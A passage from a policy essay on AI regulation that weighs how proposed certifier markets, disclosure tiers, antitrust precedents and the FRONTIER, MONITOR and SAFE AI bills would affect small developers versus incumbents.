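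Thomas suggests that, before Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt such agreements from antitrust liability. The government could then make compliance with its standards a condition of federal contracts. Participants would gain "first-mover advantage in setting norms likely to persist". Thomas offers this as a reason to join, but it is also an exclusive benefit for founders. Making the early rules expire unless a later, elected board renewed them would reduce the advantage.

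In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue that a well-designed board is not enough. They worry that the independent members' interests may gradually shift away from the public's. They propose splitting the work into three separately funded parts. Only neutral money, none of it from AI companies, would pay for deciding what "safe" means. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests.

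This separation would help newcomers more than Thomas's charge on computing providers would, because some of the largest providers, such as Amazon and Google, are also incumbents. But it would need neutral funding, which is scarce. Thomas prefers industry funding because congressional budgets are unstable.

### Competing certifiers

Another way to limit incumbents' control is to have several certifiers instead of one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which a government sets the required safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Ball's plan for private governance is voluntary, and developers certified by a licensed body would receive protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do with a model.

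If certifiers competed, a newcomer could go elsewhere when one was slow or asked for paperwork that only a large company could produce. OMB similarly says that letting suppliers choose between several standards can give them more flexibility and increase competition. A certifier that favored incumbents would also do less damage if it had no power over the others.

Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Nguyen and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest when borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. A certifier's licence therefore has to be worth more than the business the certifier could win by being lenient.

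Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a certifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. It could also lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

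The threat of losing its licence may not deter a certifier from being lenient if it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose the licence is worth $100 million in future profits and leniency brings in an extra $3 million a year. If only an accident would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, so leniency is profitable. If the government also repeats some tests at random, and this raises the yearly chance of losing the licence to 6 per cent, the expected loss rises to $6 million and leniency is no longer profitable. Governments therefore still need skilled testers even when certifiers compete.

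### Where openness has to stop

Some information is too dangerous to give to every qualified applicant. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with 100. This is a good reason to limit early access to a model that can break into computers, but it does not justify letting the developer choose its business partners when it could use a published ranking or a lottery among equally qualified applicants.

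A coalition can often share part of a secret. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details about dangerous capabilities. They want the levels defined before the first classified finding because officials tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague. A small developer could then learn how to block an attack without receiving instructions for carrying it out.

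To stop developers from training their models to pass a published test, a coalition can publish the subjects, the scoring method and the passing level but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. It can also release some old questions for practice. A model that does much better on these than on the secret ones has probably been trained on them.

Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, because models change quickly and measurements of them are still uncertain. Procedures are harder to fake over a long period than a single score, but documenting them takes staff. A 40-person company might easily pass a test of its model but struggle with an audit written for a company with thousands of employees. A coalition could ask small developers for fewer procedures and test their models more often.

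Finally, a coalition for frontier developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, excludes everyone else by definition. A 1986 European Commission decision suggests when such a limit is acceptable. The X/Open Group, an alliance of computer makers, restricted its membership while it developed common software standards. The Commission found that this harmed outsiders, who could not influence the standards or start using them as early as members. It still granted an exemption, because admitting every willing company would have made the work unmanageable and the group was willing to publish its results as quickly as possible.

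In a 2009 case about an association of organizations that check ship safety, the Commission accepted demanding membership criteria as long as they measured technical competence and did not keep out competent applicants. Experience with frontier models is a reasonable requirement for joining a group that designs tests for them but a poor one for receiving jailbreak warnings, since a company that merely hosts an open-weight model may need those warnings just as much. A coalition can keep its working groups small and give many more companies access to the results.

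### What the bills in Congress would do

Most of the *FRONTIER Act*'s provisions concern developers' duties, not their access to benefits. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as focusing oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. The July 2026 U.S. House text has three levels.

| Level | Who belongs | Main duties |
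|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a public safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed certifier, with a report at least every six months |

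The 40-person company would have none of these duties. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a frontier model but had little revenue would stay at the lowest level and could avoid most of them, because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending limit to reach a higher level. Even at the lowest level, fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

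Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small firms as computing becomes cheaper, but it would prevent officials from applying the bill to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Some details would favour established companies. A developer that was already very large would have a year to hire a certifier after the first suitable one received a licence. A company that grew to that size later would have only 90 days, though it could usually anticipate reaching the threshold. Registration fees would have to cover the cost of running the register, but officials would not have to scale them to revenue. Officials would also publish a list of registered large developers, which buyers might mistake for a list of approved ones, although registering involves no judgement of a model's safety.

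The office that would license certifiers could become a bottleneck. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position of Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the main regulations. If the office started with few staff and licensed only one or two certifiers, those certifiers would gain a head start over later entrants. Very large developers would not break the law for lack of a certifier, since their deadline depends on one having the capacity to accept work.

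Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The July version was meant to set a uniform national standard, so the revision changed at least one central feature, and the July thresholds and deadlines may change too.

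The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal would matter more under this bill than under any voluntary scheme, because a start-up could not sell its model to anyone until the office decided.
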